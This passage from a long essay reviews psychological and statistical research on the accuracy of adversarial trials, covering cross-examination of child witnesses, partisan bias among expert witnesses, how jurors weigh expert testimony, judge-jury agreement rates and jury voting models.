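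The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. In Boudreau and McCubbins's experiments, the chance of being checked made advisers reliably more honest only when they could also be fined for lying. That suggests deterrence depends on a penalty, and witnesses who stumble under cross-examination are seldom penalized for perjury. Audiences also don't seem to treat testimony as especially trustworthy. In *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion*, Nyhan (2010) told some people that a political claim came from testimony in court or Congress, and others that it came from a source such as a press release. The difference in source rarely changed what they believed. Political loyalties may have hidden an effect that would appear in an ordinary trial.

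Fear of cross-examination also discourages truthful people. Zajac and colleagues cite interviews in which many children who had testified about sexual abuse said they would not report it again. Deterrence improves verdicts only if it prevents more lies than truthful complaints, and nobody has measured whether it does.

It is also unclear whether laboratory studies exaggerate the harm to honest witnesses. The seriousness of a real trial might make people hold to the truth more firmly. But Zajac and colleagues' interviewers asked at most about 40 questions, politely and in a room at the child's school, while real cross-examinations of children can last for hours. In transcripts of real trials, 75 per cent of child complainants changed some part of their evidence under cross-examination, and adult complainants made just as many changes, but the transcripts cannot show which version was true.

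### Better questions and better-prepared witnesses

Some reforms keep cross-examination but limit how lawyers conduct it. In England, a judge can hold a ground rules hearing before trial to decide how lawyers may question a vulnerable witness. An intermediary, a communication specialist independent of both sides, may also help the witness understand the questions. In Norway, the intermediary repeats the lawyer's words exactly. This seems less promising, because children in the experiments gave in even to a friendly interviewer when the questions were confusing or suggestive. During the American dispute over sexual assault hearings at universities, one proposal was to have the accused submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would choose the most useful.

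Relying on judges and lawyers to keep questions suitable for children has not worked well. In one survey, more than 87 per cent of judges said they made sure children could understand the questions. But Davies and Seymour read the transcripts of 26 children's evidence in New Zealand and found that nobody had stepped in to stop an unsuitable question. Training lawyers has largely failed too, perhaps because lawyers sometimes confuse witnesses on purpose.

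Preparing the witness has produced clearer results. Righarts, O'Neill and colleagues gave children aged five to ten about 20 minutes of practice, with feedback, at answering cross-examination questions on an unrelated subject. These children later changed fewer of their right answers than unprepared children did, and were no more likely to keep their wrong ones. Warning children that the questions would be difficult did not have this effect. The benefit of practice faded with time, and even the prepared children were less accurate under cross-examination than before it.

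Preparation can also make a mistaken witness more convincing. In a 1981 experiment by Wells and colleagues, someone playing a prosecutor told eyewitnesses to a staged theft to rehearse their answers because the defence would try to discredit them. Those who had identified the wrong person then became more confident. Unlike the children, who had practised on something else, these witnesses had practised defending their own account, so courts may need to control what a witness rehearses.

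When Zajac and colleagues reviewed the reforms in 2012, no systematic research had measured how intermediaries who rephrase questions affect the quality of children's evidence. O'Neill and Zajac's finding that simple questions do much less damage indirectly supports using intermediaries. But nearly all of the children in that study had initially answered accurately, so the study could not show whether simpler questions would also expose a false account.

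## Conflicting expert witnesses before lay fact-finders

Courts allow expert opinions because some questions, such as whether a chemical caused an illness, require knowledge that jurors and most judges lack. In adversarial procedure each side usually hires its own expert, and the two often disagree. The fact-finder must then choose between them without that knowledge. Imwinkelried (2020) recounts that Learned Hand, later a famous American judge, described this dilemma in 1901. Two opposed experts may both believe what they say, unlike the advisers in Boudreau and McCubbins's maths experiments, who knew the right answer and sometimes lied about it.

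### What working for one side does to an expert

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sex offenders from their case files using two standard instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) requires experts to judge an offender's personality, and a score of 30 is the usual threshold for psychopathy. The Static-99R estimates the risk of reoffending mainly from recorded facts such as age and earlier convictions.

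Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the deception. The experts received free training and returned three weeks later for what they thought was ordinary consulting work at $100 a file. A retired lawyer talked to them for 15 minutes, telling half that he represented the prosecution and the other half the defence. All the experts then scored the same three real cases, and some scored a fourth. Only four guessed that they were in an experiment.

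On each of the three main cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference on either instrument was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, at that difference a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 per cent of the time, rather than the half expected if the two groups scored alike. Among all possible pairs of a prosecution expert and a defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29 per cent. Ordinary measurement error should produce this in fewer than 3 per cent of pairs.

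The lawyers in this experiment could not pick sympathetic experts, so the difference must have come from the experts' belief that they were working for one side. But the offenders had no known correct scores. The prosecution experts may have scored too high or the defence experts too low, and a court that averaged their scores could not be sure of being right. The effect could be larger in real trials, because experts spend much longer with their lawyers and may want to be hired again, or smaller, because they expect someone to challenge their scores in public.

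The effect was weaker on the Static-99R, which requires less judgement, but experts can still choose how to present a score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey of 109 evaluators, in which those who usually worked for the defence favoured reporting scores in ways that conveyed the lowest possible risk.

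A German experiment also found bias in the reasons participants gave rather than in their ratings. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case, told each that the defence, the victim's side or the court had hired them, and asked how credible the child's statement was. The ratings did not differ significantly, but participants working for the defence gave more emphasis to evidence against the child's statement than those working for the victim's side. A structured method for comparing rival explanations, borrowed from intelligence analysis, did not reduce the difference. More than half of the participants were students, so experienced experts might do better, although Murrie's experienced experts did not.

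### Experts who already agree with their side

Even when experts are honest and nobody has influenced them, a court can get a distorted picture of expert opinion, because the parties choose which experts it hears. Kim (2016), in *Adversarial Bias, Litigation, and the Daubert Test*, quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Haw's example of a hundred experts, ninety-nine of whom agree. Each side calls one of them, and the jury sees an even split.

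Experts also select themselves. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists whether they would take on death penalty cases. Eighteen would work only for the defence, and none would work only for the prosecution. On a scale from 1 to 9, where higher numbers mean more support for the death penalty, these eighteen averaged 2.0, compared with 3.3 for the 140 who would work for either side. Self-selection was therefore real but limited, since those 140 made up two-thirds of the sample. The survey did not cover selection by lawyers, who can consult several experts and call the most helpful one.

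Kim argues that some parties have no reason to prefer a biased expert. Suppose a claimant must prove that a factory polluted a river. An expert's tests have a 40 per cent chance of finding evidence of pollution, a 30 per cent chance of finding evidence against it and a 30 per cent chance of finding nothing useful. If the factory's expert finds nothing, a claimant with an honest expert wins 40 per cent of the time. An expert who hid unfavourable results would not improve those odds, because the claimant loses without favourable evidence anyway. The factory wins unless somebody proves pollution, so it gains from an expert who would hide evidence of it.

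This depends on Kim's assumption that the evidence is verifiable, which fits laboratory tests of river water better than PCL-R scores. The experts in Murrie's study shifted their scores without hiding anything. When experts give opinions of that kind, a friendly expert is as useful to the side with the burden of proof as to its opponent.

### Whether jurors notice flawed research

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the psychologist Margaret Kovera reviews about 25 years of experiments on how well courts detect bad science. In several of them, an expert in a sexual harassment case described her own study of how sexually suggestive material affects men's behaviour towards women at work. The researchers gave some participants a sound version of the study and others a seriously flawed one. One flawed version had no control group of men who had not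 seen the material, so nobody could tell whether the material had changed anything.

Judges were as willing to admit the flawed studies as the sound one. Lawyers were no better at telling them apart. Whatever the quality of the research, 95 per cent said they would try to have the expert's testimony excluded, and they questioned the design of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones. Mock jurors also failed to notice missing control groups and other basic faults.

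Cross-examination helped jurors recognise a missing control group, but not see that a test was unreliable or failed to measure what it was meant to. A lawyer can explain in a sentence why a comparison is necessary. The other faults take longer to explain, and a lawyer first has to notice them.

### Discerning jurors and sceptical jurors

An opposing expert should be better than a lawyer at finding such faults. In 2008 Lora Levett and Kovera tested whether opposing experts help jurors. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which an expert testified for the defence, and the researchers varied the quality of that expert's research. The prosecution called no expert, an ordinary opposing expert, or one who criticised the defence expert's methods. Jurors voted guilty more often when there was an opposing expert of either kind, whether or not the defence expert's research was sound. According to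 *Making Science Clear in Court*, the disagreement made jurors doubt that other scientists accepted the research, and they came to doubt both experts.

Suppose that jurors believe 70 per cent of sound testimony and 60 per cent of flawed testimony. An opposing expert who made them more discerning might leave belief in sound testimony at 70 per cent and cut belief in flawed testimony to 30. One who made them more sceptical might cut the figures to 40 and 30. Jurors believe equally little flawed testimony in both cases, but the sceptical jurors also reject much of the sound testimony. They are then more likely to decide against whichever side needs an expert to make its case.

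Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, also found general scepticism with other trials and other kinds of research. Kovera's review mentions one exception, a 2015 experiment in which the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors each flaw and explain why it undermined the conclusion. Those jurors did distinguish good research from bad. This is only one result, but it suggests that part of the problem is how experts usually present criticism.

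Studies of forensic evidence look more favourable to opposing experts. Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich, in *The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony*, found that most mock jurors would convict on a firearms examiner's uncontradicted testimony, and that guilty verdicts fell significantly when the defence called its own expert. However, the defence expert lowered jurors' trust in firearms examination generally. A study has to include both strong and weak prosecution evidence to show whether jurors became more discerning, because a fall in convictions alone cannot show this.

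The kind of rebuttal also matters. In *Battling to a draw*, Mitchell and Garrett (2021) showed 1,716 adults a mock trial with fingerprint evidence. Some heard a defence expert explain that examiners can make mistakes. Others heard a defence expert who had examined the print and concluded either that it was too poor to use or that it was not the defendant's. All of these rebuttals weakened the prosecution's evidence, but those based on a fresh examination weakened it most. This is a mixed result for the adversarial method, because jurors can follow an explanation of why errors happen but must take a second examiner's reading of the print largely on trust.

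Jurors can also respond sensibly to criticism. In Cooper, Scanlon and Shooter's *Juror Certainty about Firearms Evidence* (2025), 114 people rated how certain they were about a firearms examiner's statements. The more certain the examiner sounded, the more certain they were. Cross-examination about scientific criticism of the field reduced their certainty, and re-examination did not restore it. But the lawyer's only point in re-examination was that courts routinely accept such evidence, which is weak evidence that it is accurate.

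### Credentials and clear explanations

Jurors who cannot follow an expert's argument may rely on the expert's credentials instead. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 mock jurors a videotaped trial in which two scientists disagreed about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs had caused a worker's illness. They varied one expert's credentials and the complexity of the testimony. Strong credentials made the expert more persuasive only when the testimony was highly complex. When it was simpler, jurors relied mainly on its content.

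The experiment was small, with about 13 people in each condition, and credentials mattered less in a much larger set of studies. In *The Message or the Messenger*, Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025) ran three mock-jury studies with 1,853 participants in total. A single expert testified that DNA on a murdered woman's car door matched the defendant's. Jurors rated an expert with a doctorate as more expert than one with a bachelor's degree, but were not reliably more likely to convict. The best predictor of a guilty vote was how satisfying they found the expert's explanation. In the first study, each extra point of satisfaction on a seven-point scale was associated with almost twice the odds of a guilty vote.

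That does not show that a good explanation causes convictions, because jurors who already thought the defendant guilty may have been easier to satisfy. So in the third study, the researchers varied the explanation. In the weaker version, the expert gave the same conclusion and grounds but sounded less confident and kept saying "like". Jurors rated this expert less knowledgeable, and those who gave lower ratings were less likely to convict, but the change of wording had no significant overall effect on verdicts. The studies also do not show what happens when two experts compete, or when testimony is as hard to follow as in the PCB trial.

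Satisfaction is a poor guide if people can feel they understand something nobody has explained. Jones and Haga (2025), in *You Understand, So I Understand*, told participants about invented discoveries, such as cave formations that hum. Participants thought they understood a discovery better when they read that scientists understood it, even without an explanation. In a second study with 396 people, a forensic evaluator testified about a scientific technique at a mock court hearing. When people learned that the evaluator understood the technique, they found the evaluator more credible and gave the testimony more weight.

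### How a novice could choose between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a layperson can have good reason to trust one rival expert over another. He suggested looking at how the experts argue, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. For example, a listener who cannot check the experts' premises may still notice that one answers every objection while the other avoids them. Goldman accepted that this is weaker evidence than understanding the argument, and that skill in debate can mislead.

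In Gittings and colleagues' third study, a hesitant manner made the expert seem less knowledgeable, even though the substance of the testimony was the same. Lawyers also choose experts partly for how well they speak, so a fluent answer is weaker evidence of knowledge in court than in a conversation between scientists.

The number of experts on each side would often be more useful. Goldman pointed out that additional supporters count only if they formed their views at least partly independently, since people who would repeat a leader's opinion whether or not it was true add no evidence. But jurors often can't see even independent agreement. In Haw's example, they hear one expert from each side and cannot tell that experts actually divide ninety-nine to one. Levett and Kovera's jurors seem to have been misled in roughly this way, treating one hired critic as a sign of wider disagreement.

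Credentials and interests help a juror less when the two experts are alike, as when both are professors and both receive a fee. Murrie's results suggest that the juror should expect each expert to lean towards the side that pays, but some experts lean much more than others and may not know it. When the researchers showed participants their scores, many thought that other kinds of experts were at risk of bias. Those in public jobs suspected private practitioners, and older and younger experts blamed each other.

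Goldman thought track records especially promising because an outsider can sometimes check them. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it occurs when predicted. Courtroom experts seldom get such clear feedback, since nobody may ever learn whether a bullet came from the defendant's gun. Proficiency tests, which give examiners samples with known answers, are the obvious substitute. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, warn that the value of a test depends on its design and scoring. One recent test of firearms examiners produced a false-positive rate of nearly 20 per cent, but an easy test could give poor examiners an excellent record. Jurors would again have to rely on an expert to tell them how hard the test was.

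### Screening by judges

One remedy is to stop unreliable testimony from reaching the jury. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the United States Supreme Court required federal judges to decide whether scientific evidence is reliable and relevant enough to admit. Under an earlier rule, many judges had asked only whether scientists in the field generally accepted it. General acceptance still counts under Daubert, but judges also consider whether the theory is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed the research, and how often the technique gives wrong results. Later decisions extended the rule to experts who are not scientists. The Court expected cross-examination and opposing experts to deal with any bad science that judges admitted.

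Kovera's experiments cast doubt on both parts of this plan, since judges did not screen out the flawed studies and the later safeguards worked only sometimes. Judges also cannot learn much from lawyers' objections if nearly all lawyers object to nearly everything. Training may help, as Jones and Haga cite research in which judges with formal scientific training were more willing to admit valid testimony, while judges without it were more willing to admit flawed testimony.

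Some judges admit the expert but restrict the wording. Stetson University (2025) reports that in July 2025 an Illinois judge considered an experiment on such restrictions before barring a firearms examiner's opinion. In the experiment, 47.3 per cent of mock jurors voted guilty when the examiner "identified" the defendant's gun as the source of a bullet. The milder-sounding statement that the marks were "consistent with" the gun made no difference, with 47.6 per cent voting guilty. "Could not exclude" reduced the figure to 32.7 per cent.

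### Neutral experts and joint questioning

A court can also appoint its own expert. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, model when this would work better than choosing between partisans. In their model, everyone sees the same evidence, and each side offers an interpretation of it. If the court can always tell which interpretation fits better, a side that exaggerates would lose to an opponent whose interpretation is slightly closer to the truth. Both sides therefore propose the best interpretation, and a neutral expert would add nothing.

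If the court makes mistakes, a party can gain from its expert's exaggeration. Suppose the evidence best supports damages of £100,000, but the defendant's expert says £80,000 and the claimant's says £160,000. The court finds the defendant's expert more credible, but sides with that expert only two times out of three. The average award is then about £107,000, which is too high because the claimant's less plausible figure is further from £100,000. In the model, this happens when the evidence counts less heavily against exaggeration in one direction than in the other. The bias shrinks as the evidence grows or the court becomes better at judging the experts.

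A neutral expert who found the best interpretation would remove the bias, but the model assumes that such an expert is available and correct. In Neal's survey, psychologists who would take death penalty cases supported the death penalty somewhat more than those who refused all of them, so a court choosing among willing experts would not get a cross-section of the profession. Jurors would also lose the opposing expert who might point out a mistake, and Kovera's experiments suggest that they would seldom notice it themselves.

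Blinding is a more modest change. The pathologist Bernard Ackerman, whom Kim mentions, refused to learn which side was consulting him until he had formed an opinion. Blinding should prevent most of the bias that Murrie and colleagues measured, since their experts differed only in which side they thought had hired them. It would not stop a lawyer from discarding a blinded opinion and asking another expert, unless the court required each side to disclose every expert it consulted.

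Australian courts often have opposing experts testify together, which lawyers call hot-tubbing. The experts usually meet before the hearing and write down where they agree and disagree. They then sit side by side, answer the judge's questions and comment on each other's answers. In principle, this addresses several of the problems above. The written list shows the court how much the experts agree on, and an expert who makes a weak technical claim must defend it to someone who understands it. If two PCL-R scores were six points apart, the judge could go through the checklist to find which judgements produced the gap.

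Under this arrangement, the parties still choose the experts, and the more confident speaker may dominate. It developed mainly in cases that a judge decides alone, so experience with it may not apply to juries. Direct evidence about its accuracy is scarce. Kovera has run three experiments on joint expert testimony, but was still analysing the data when she described them in *Expert Evidence*.

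## How accurate juries are

Jurors who misjudge an expert can still reach the right verdict if the other evidence is clear. Since nobody knows the right verdict in most trials, researchers have compared the jury's decision with the opinion of the judge at the same trial. In the first large comparison, *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal trials from the 1950s without a jury. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005) repeated the exercise in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, using 318 trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C.

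### Where judges and juries disagree

The table counts each hung jury (one that could not agree on a verdict) as half a conviction and half an acquittal.

| Outcome | Kalven and Zeisel | Eisenberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and jury both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Judge and jury both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |

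Judges and juries agreed in 78 per cent of the earlier trials and 75 per cent of the later ones. When they disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, calculated that chance alone would produce 62 per cent agreement, because judges and juries both convict most defendants. The judges' answers were hypothetical, and they might have been more cautious if their decisions would actually send someone to prison.

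Kalven and Zeisel found similar agreement, 79 per cent, in personal injury suits. According to *Decisionmaking About General Damages*, juries in these cases were no more inclined than judges to favour the claimant. The leniency in criminal trials therefore doesn't come from general sympathy for one side. Kalven and Zeisel thought juries took reasonable doubt more seriously than judges did, but also that some juries weighed the evidence differently, felt sorry for the defendant or disliked the law. They believed that close evidence "liberated" jurors to act on values outside the law (Farrell and Givelber 2010, *Liberation Reconsidered*). A jury that acquits for this reason may still know what happened.

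Eisenberg and colleagues found most support for the first explanation, that juries demand stronger proof. In trials where the judge rated the evidence as middling, the judge would have convicted 35 defendants whom the jury acquitted, and acquitted 10 whom the jury convicted. The pattern was nearly the same in trials where the jurors rated the evidence as middling. In a 1971 survey by Simon and Mahan, however, judges asked to express reasonable doubt as a probability required 89 per cent certainty to convict, while jurors required only 79 per cent. But only 25 jurors took part, and a survey answer may be a poor guide to how someone votes.

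Juries agreed with judges in 76 per cent of the trials that judges rated as simple and 81 per cent of those they rated as moderately complex. If juries often failed to understand the evidence, agreement should have been lower in the more complex trials. It did fall to 7 out of 13 in highly complex trials, but that is too few trials to support a conclusion. Agreement varied more by location, from close to 90 per cent in Los Angeles and Phoenix to about 65 per cent in the Bronx and Washington. Eisenberg and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank juries, because lawyers who expect local juries to be lenient will settle some cases and take others to trial.

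### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement can be turned into an estimate of accuracy with two assumptions. Suppose that the judge and the jury are each right with probability *p*, and that an error by one makes an error by the other no more likely. There are only two verdicts, so they agree when both are right or both are wrong. The rate of agreement is then

*A* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

When agreement *A* is 0.78, accuracy *p* is about 0.87, so the jury is wrong in roughly one trial in eight. Spencer leaves out hung juries, which raises agreement to 80 per cent in the older trials, giving an accuracy of 89 per cent, and to 77 per cent in the newer ones, giving 87 per cent.

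The equation has a second solution, in which judge and jury are each right only 13 per cent of the time. The agreement rate cannot rule this out, because a judge and jury who were both usually wrong would also usually agree. Spencer uses the higher figure and acknowledges that it may overstate how accurate juries are.

Shared errors are a more serious problem. Suppose that in 10 trials out of 100, a convincing but mistaken eyewitness fools both judge and jury, so they agree in all 10. To reach 78 agreements, they need to agree in only 68 of the other 90, which they would do if each were right in about 86 per cent of those 90. The jury would then be right in about 77 trials out of 100, although the formula would still give 87. Judges and juries hear the same witnesses and often live in the same community, so they are likely to share some errors. Spencer therefore treats 87 per cent as optimistic.

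That conclusion also requires judges to be at least as accurate as juries. Bennett & Bennett (2007), a lawyer's blog, objected that Spencer had assumed this without showing it, so critics of juries could not use the result as a reason to abolish them. The objection is right about the simple formula. The 77 per cent agreement in the newer trials is consistent with juries being right 82 per cent of the time if judges are ten percentage points more accurate than juries, or 92 per cent if judges are ten points less accurate.

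An average also hides a large difference between easy and hard cases. Spencer cites an analysis by Gastwirth and Sinclair of part of Kalven and Zeisel's data. Judge and jury agreed in 614 of the 675 trials that the judge called clear, but in only 307 of the 516 that the judge called close. The same formula gives accuracy of about 95 per cent in the clear trials and 72 per cent in the close ones. Vaccari's model similarly predicts that mistakes cluster in close disputes, though the reason may be different.

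Spencer also fitted a statistical model that used the ratings of the evidence in the newer trials to estimate each kind of error separately. It implies that 28 out of 100 defendants are not guilty, and that juries convict 7 of those 28 and acquit 10 of the 72 who are guilty. About one convicted defendant in ten would be innocent. Judges would convict 10 or 11 of the innocent and acquit only 1 of the guilty. Judges would thus make fewer mistakes overall but convict more innocent people, so which is better depends on how much worse a false conviction is than a false acquittal.

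These estimates are much less secure than the simple one. The difference in how often judges and juries convict the innocent could easily be due to chance, and the model still leaves out evidence that is strong but misleading. It is also unclear what the model counts as guilt, because it may classify a guilty person as innocent if judge and jury both acquit for lack of proof. Spencer wrote that the estimates were no basis for any action except further studies.

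Juror accuracy can also be estimated without knowing the correct verdicts in advance. *Estimating Juror Accuracy, Juror Ability, and the Relationship Between Them* (2011) gave five short written cases to 1,318 adults and used a model from educational testing to infer the correct verdicts from the pattern of answers. The inferred verdicts matched the judge's instructions on the law, which is useful evidence that such a model can identify legally correct answers. But the cases were written summaries, so the study tested how people apply the law to a given account, which is easier than working out what happened from live witnesses.

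### How jurors turn evidence into a story

Jurors hear evidence out of order. One witness describes the end of a fight, another describes an argument the week before, and nobody explains what the defendant was thinking. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, argue that jurors cope by arranging the events into a story, linked by cause and intention, and filling the gaps from what they know of similar events. When the judge explains the possible verdicts, they choose the one that fits their story best. They are more confident if the story is complete, consistent and plausible, and if no rival story works as well.

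In interviews, mock jurors who chose different verdicts had different stories in mind but understood the law in much the same way. In a memory test, they tended to "recognise" statements that fitted their verdict, including some that nobody had made at the trial. Neither result shows that the story produced the verdict, since people could decide first and then invent a story to justify their verdict.

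Pennington and Hastie therefore varied how easy it was to build each side's story. They gave 130 students a recorded summary of a real murder trial in which the defendant claimed self-defence, with 50 statements for the prosecution followed by 50 for the defence. Each side's statements followed either the order of events or the order in which witnesses had mentioned them at the trial. The table shows the percentage of students who voted guilty.

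| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59 | 78 |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31 | 63 |

Every student heard the same 100 statements, so the 47-percentage-point difference in guilty votes came from the order of the statements alone. Whichever verdict was correct, most students in one of the two extreme groups got it wrong. But when both sides used the same order, the result was nearly the same whether that order was clear or jumbled. Good storytelling by one lawyer seems to cancel good storytelling by the other, which supports the adversarial method as long as the lawyers are about equally skilled.

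Lawyers can also prepare jurors for a story before they hear any evidence. *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (Hastie, 1999) describes an experiment in which 75 per cent of mock jurors convicted when the opening statement introduced the prosecution's story and 40 per cent when it introduced the defence's. Hastie also argues that a weak defence story is worse than none, because it makes the prosecution's story look better. The evidence for this is thin. Conviction rates were 48 to 54 per cent with a weak defence story and 42 to 45 per cent without one, a difference that could be due to chance.

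Hastie and Pennington, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, report that jurors who judge by stories give too much weight to a story's coherence and too little to whether its sources are believable. Jurors also use the story to interpret the law. In one case, they had to decide whether a man claiming self-defence had used "all means to avoid combat", and many denied him a defence that the law allowed because they concluded that he should never have been at the scene. Four trial judges who considered similar cases also built stories, but spent more time on the credibility of witnesses and compared the facts with cases they had decided before. This sample is too small to show that experience makes people more accurate.

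Jurors also differ in how they reason. *How Well Do Jurors Reason?* describes a range, from jurors who pick out evidence for a single story and ignore whatever conflicts with it to jurors who construct several accounts and test each against the evidence. Those who relied on a single story chose more extreme verdicts and felt very certain, so a juror's confidence may be a poor guide to how carefully that juror has considered the other side.

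Experiments led by Simon (2004) suggest that people form a theory of a case even when they have no decision to make. Participants rated arguments separately, read a case that included them, and then rated them again. The second time, they rated the arguments for one side as stronger and those for the other as weaker. This happened even when the researchers told them to put off deciding, or asked them only to memorise or understand the case. A jury may therefore have partly made up its mind before the last witness, which matters for Fuller's claim that hearing two advocates keeps the question open for longer. However, the experiments do not show that one neutral presenter would do better, and Thibaut and Walker's students resisted an expectation of guilt better when they heard two advocates.

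### The strength of the evidence and the race of the defendant

Even if the order of evidence influences a jury, the jury could still convict mainly when the evidence is strong. The figures below come from the trials Eisenberg and colleagues studied, grouped by how strongly the judge thought the evidence favoured conviction.

| Judge's rating of the evidence | Trials | Jury convicted | Judge would have convicted |
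|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 26 | 46% | 27% |
| Medium | 149 | 61% | 78% |
| Strong | 113 | 87% | 99% |

Juries convicted more often as the evidence got stronger, but their conviction rate rose less sharply than that of judges. Part of this difference is expected, because the judges rated the evidence themselves and are likely to agree with their own ratings. Juries convicted in 17 per cent of the cases that jurors rated weak and 98 per cent of those they rated strong. But jurors filled in their questionnaires after the verdict, and people who have just convicted someone have a reason to remember the evidence as strong. The judges rated the evidence before they knew the verdict, so their ratings give a fairer test of the jury. The juries' convictions on weak evidence may be less alarming than they look, because judges would also have convicted in about a quarter of the weak cases, which suggests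 that "weak" may mean weak for a case that a prosecutor chose to bring.

Race is harder to study, because juries with more black members tend to sit in different places and hear different cases. Juries that acquitted a defendant the judge would have convicted were 37 per cent black on average, compared with 20 to 23 per cent for other juries. When Eisenberg and colleagues controlled for the evidence, the charge and the location, they found no reliable sign that juries with more black members convicted less often.

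*The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2010) avoided this problem by using day-to-day changes in Florida's jury pools, the groups of people from whom courts pick juries. Whether a pool includes any black people is largely a matter of luck, so the cases should be about equally strong on days with and without black people in the pool. In felony trials between 2000 and 2010, juries from all-white pools convicted black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. When the pool included at least one black person, the gap disappeared.

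The two studies are compatible. Eisenberg and colleagues looked at convictions overall, and a jury's make-up could change the conviction gap between black and white defendants without changing the total much. The Florida study has the stronger design, but it cannot identify which verdicts were wrong. The all-white pools may have produced too many convictions of black defendants, too few of white defendants, or both. But the facts of a case do not depend on who reported for jury duty that day, so if the jury pool changes verdicts, some of those verdicts must be mistaken.

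### What twelve jurors add to one

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet gave a reason to trust groups. If each juror is more likely than not to be right, jurors make their mistakes independently, and the majority decides, then a larger jury is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches certainty as it grows. For example, if each juror is right 70 per cent of the time, a jury of 3 is right 78 per cent of the time and a jury of 11 is right 92 per cent of the time. The theorem also implies that if each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger jury is less accurate. If each juror is right 40 per cent of the time, a jury of 11 is right 25 per cent of the time.

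Jurors who watch the same trial cannot fully meet the condition of independence. If the testimony in one trial out of ten misleads every juror, no jury can be right more than 90 per cent of the time, whatever its size. A group can also magnify an influence that its members share. In Pennington and Hastie's experiment, 31 per cent of participants voted guilty when the evidence came in one order and 78 per cent when it came in another. If juries of 11 were drawn at random from each of these groups and decided by majority without discussion, about 9 per cent of juries from the first group and 98 per cent from the second would convict.

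Most American criminal juries must also be unanimous, which seems to protect the innocent because a single doubter can prevent a conviction. In 1998 the political scientists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed how this protection could fail. A juror's vote makes a difference only if all the others vote guilty. A juror with doubts may therefore reason that, if the vote matters, the other eleven jurors have seen signs of guilt and the doubts are probably wrong.

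Suppose that half of all defendants are guilty, that each of 12 jurors privately forms the right impression 70 per cent of the time, and that no juror wants to convict without being at least 90 per cent sure. If everyone voted on their own impression, a unanimous jury would convict almost no innocent defendants, but only 1.4 per cent of guilty ones. A lone doubter who knew that the other eleven were voting on their impressions would put the odds of guilt at about 4,800 to 1 and vote guilty too. But if every doubter voted guilty, a guilty vote would carry no information. In equilibrium, doubters vote guilty about half the time. The table compares this with a rule that requires only eight guilty votes, under which jurors do best to follow their own impressions.

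| Rule | Guilty defendants convicted | Innocent defendants convicted | Share of convicted people who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 votes | 13.5% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| At least 8 votes | 72% | 1% | 1.3% |

An innocent defendant is slightly safer under unanimity, but a conviction is weaker evidence of guilt. Under unanimity, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant stays near 0.5 per cent however large the jury becomes. If the rule instead requires a fixed share of votes, such as two-thirds, that chance falls towards zero as the jury grows.

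In the model, jurors vote without talking, but real jurors can compare impressions first. If all 12 want the same thing, they have no reason to hide their doubts, and if they learn that they are split seven to five, they can acquit. Any failure to agree also counts as an acquittal in the model. In practice, 5.5 per cent of Kalven and Zeisel's juries and 8.8 per cent of those in the newer study were hung, and prosecutors can usually retry the defendants in such cases. The reasoning is most likely to apply to a juror who cares about the right answer, keeps quiet and defers to the others.

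It is uncertain how much deliberation changes verdicts. Kalven and Zeisel reconstructed juries' first ballots and found that the side with the initial majority won about nine times out of ten. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries and found that the initial division of votes was among the factors that consistently affected the outcome. The initial majority is often right, and discussion may correct some of the cases in which it isn't, so calling deliberation pointless, as *A Jury of One* notes some writers have, goes too far. Jurors may also have argued about the evidence before they first voted. Still, these results give little reason to expect deliberation to correct the verdict when most jurors have accepted the wrong story.

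Discussion seems to favour the defence. In experiments that MacCoun and Kerr published in 1988, evenly divided mock juries moved towards acquittal more often than towards conviction when the standard was reasonable doubt, but not when it was whether guilt was more likely than not. A juror arguing for acquittal has to defend only a doubt, which is easier than defending a whole account of the crime. But discussion cannot fully explain why juries are more lenient than judges, because PoliSciData's *Do Judges and Juries See Cases Differently?* finds that judges are also more severe than individual jurors free of any group influence.

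### Evidence that jurors are told to ignore

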